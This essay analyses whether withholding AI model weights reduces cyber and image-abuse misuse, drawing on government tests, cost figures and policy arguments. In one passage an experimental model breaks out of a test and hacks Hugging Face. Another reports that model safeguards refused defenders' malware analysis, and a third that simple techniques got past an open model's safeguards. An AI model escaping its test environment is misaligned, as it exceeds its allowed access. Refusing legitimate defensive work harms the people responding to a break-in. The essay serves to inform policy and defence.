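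These figures are imprecise. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse in the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an even older model that was never at the frontier. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on the easier of two networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to be meaningful. The networks had no human defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

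The gap also depends on the test. Based on K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, one would have expected a much longer wait than based on AISI's tasks, yet K3's successor caught up with Mythos 5 on the simulated networks within months. These results don't apply to biology or image generation, where nobody has shown that the gap is the same.

Open models may also be cheaper for an attacker. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost, at the developers' listed prices, about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, which makes up for some of the difference in skill.

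### What a few months are worth

A delay is worth more if people use it to make the later release less harmful. The sum above leaves this out, because it counts only the harm prevented during the T months.

Anthropic tried to use the delay in this way. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked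 on Anthropic's own protected models.

Anthropic sells the models it withholds, so it has an interest in showing that withholding works. The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many were repaired, and a repair protects only people who install it. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the corrected browser reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and that the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Finding flaws faster than users receive the repairs can therefore show attackers which flaws to exploit.

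A delay of four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser, which updates itself within days or weeks of a release. It is probably too short for hospital equipment or factory controllers, which owners may patch once a year or never. The delay therefore mainly benefits organisations that already update quickly and the large software makers that get early access to the withheld model.

AISI also regards the delay between closed and open models as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. Martin cites the NCSC's assessment that open models will probably match today's closed frontier in 2027. Two OpenAI models have completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed. If the delay stays the same, defenders know roughly when to expect an open model that can do this, but only because somebody tested a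 closed model first.

### Whether restriction stops misuse or moves it

Many people think the debate over withholding weights is settled because capable models are already public. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the world using Chinese ones, with whatever safeguards their developers chose. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance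 and safety standards.

The argument that releasing weights adds no marginal risk holds for models no better than those already released. It is much weaker for a model several months ahead of them, because the developer that publishes the first open model at a new capability level does add some risk.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the stronger claim that restriction can increase risk. He argues that people who can't get a model legally and have no supervised alternative will turn to informal channels, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit what they do. He prefers open weights on chips that can prove what they are running, overseen by an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

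His evidence shows evasion more clearly than displacement. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling involved processors, not models, and it doesn't show how many buyers gave up. Most of the employees were trying to get their work done. Neither case involves abusers who switched from a closed model to an open one and did more damage with it.

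It helps to say what displacement would have to look like for restriction to backfire. Suppose that a fraction d of the abusers whom a seller turns away go elsewhere, and that each does k times as much harm there as they would have done on the original service. Restriction increases the harm these people do only if

d × k > 1

If half of the misusers give up, the rest would each have to do more than twice as much harm as before for total harm to rise. That could happen if a host that kept no logs let them continue for months instead of days. It's less likely if the substitute model is weaker or harder to use.

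Kamachee and colleagues argue that making misuse more difficult meaningfully reduces harm even when it can't prevent it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Grok, although it was a closed service. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that abusing a person's picture previously required: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps in one public reply, and output rose fourteenfold in nine days. When X began charging for the feature, the number of images fell significantly. Most of those users could have used a nudify site before December 2025 but apparently had not.

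Other things changed at the same time. Musk advertised the feature to his followers, the public setting made humiliating someone part of the appeal, and after January some users probably moved to Grok's app, where nobody could count their images. So convenience can't explain the whole rise. But a change of that size would be hard to explain if d were close to one, since determined abusers would have been making similar numbers of images elsewhere all along.

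Organised hackers have money and skill, and they can choose between open models and resold accounts, as the NCSC found. AISI put the cost of each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42 in its tests. For this group d may well be close to one, and a closed seller's refusal delays them little longer than it takes to switch. Withholding weights therefore seems to hinder casual abusers more than the people who could do the most damage, except during the months when no open model is good enough for the latter.

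### What restriction costs defenders

According to Hall, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Its weights were private and it was running under OpenAI's supervision, but this did not prevent the attack. Safeguards on similar American models then led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2.

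The refusals were predictable because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker when both pasted in the same code and asked what it does. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the request, buy another account or wait, but a company in the middle of a break-in has less time to get around a refusal.

Special access can solve part of the problem. Project Glasswing gave approved defenders a model that the public could not use. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, who says that some providers make exceptions for defensive research. Academics who study attacks find it much harder to get such access, she says, although defenders rely on their work to learn what to expect. Defenders also need approval before an emergency, which a large bank can arrange but a small hospital may not know is available.

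A seller that withholds its weights can also take away abilities that defenders were using. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December 2026 that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to look for ways to break encryption. That may be a reasonable precaution, but it also stops people from checking whether their own encryption is weak. An organisation with its own copy of an open model can count on keeping it. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, along with being able to run a model privately without sending data back to its developer. Someone investigating a break-in particularly needs that privacy, because the evidence may contain passwords and customers' records.

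Safety researchers also depend on open weights. Some of the work done by AISI's Model Transparency team requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't do it through an API. Closed developers could lend their weights to vetted researchers, as Thinking Machines proposes to do before a release, but each developer would decide whom to trust and what they could publish. That control is a weakness. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports, for example, that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the same kind of abuse that its chatbot, Grok, was producing.
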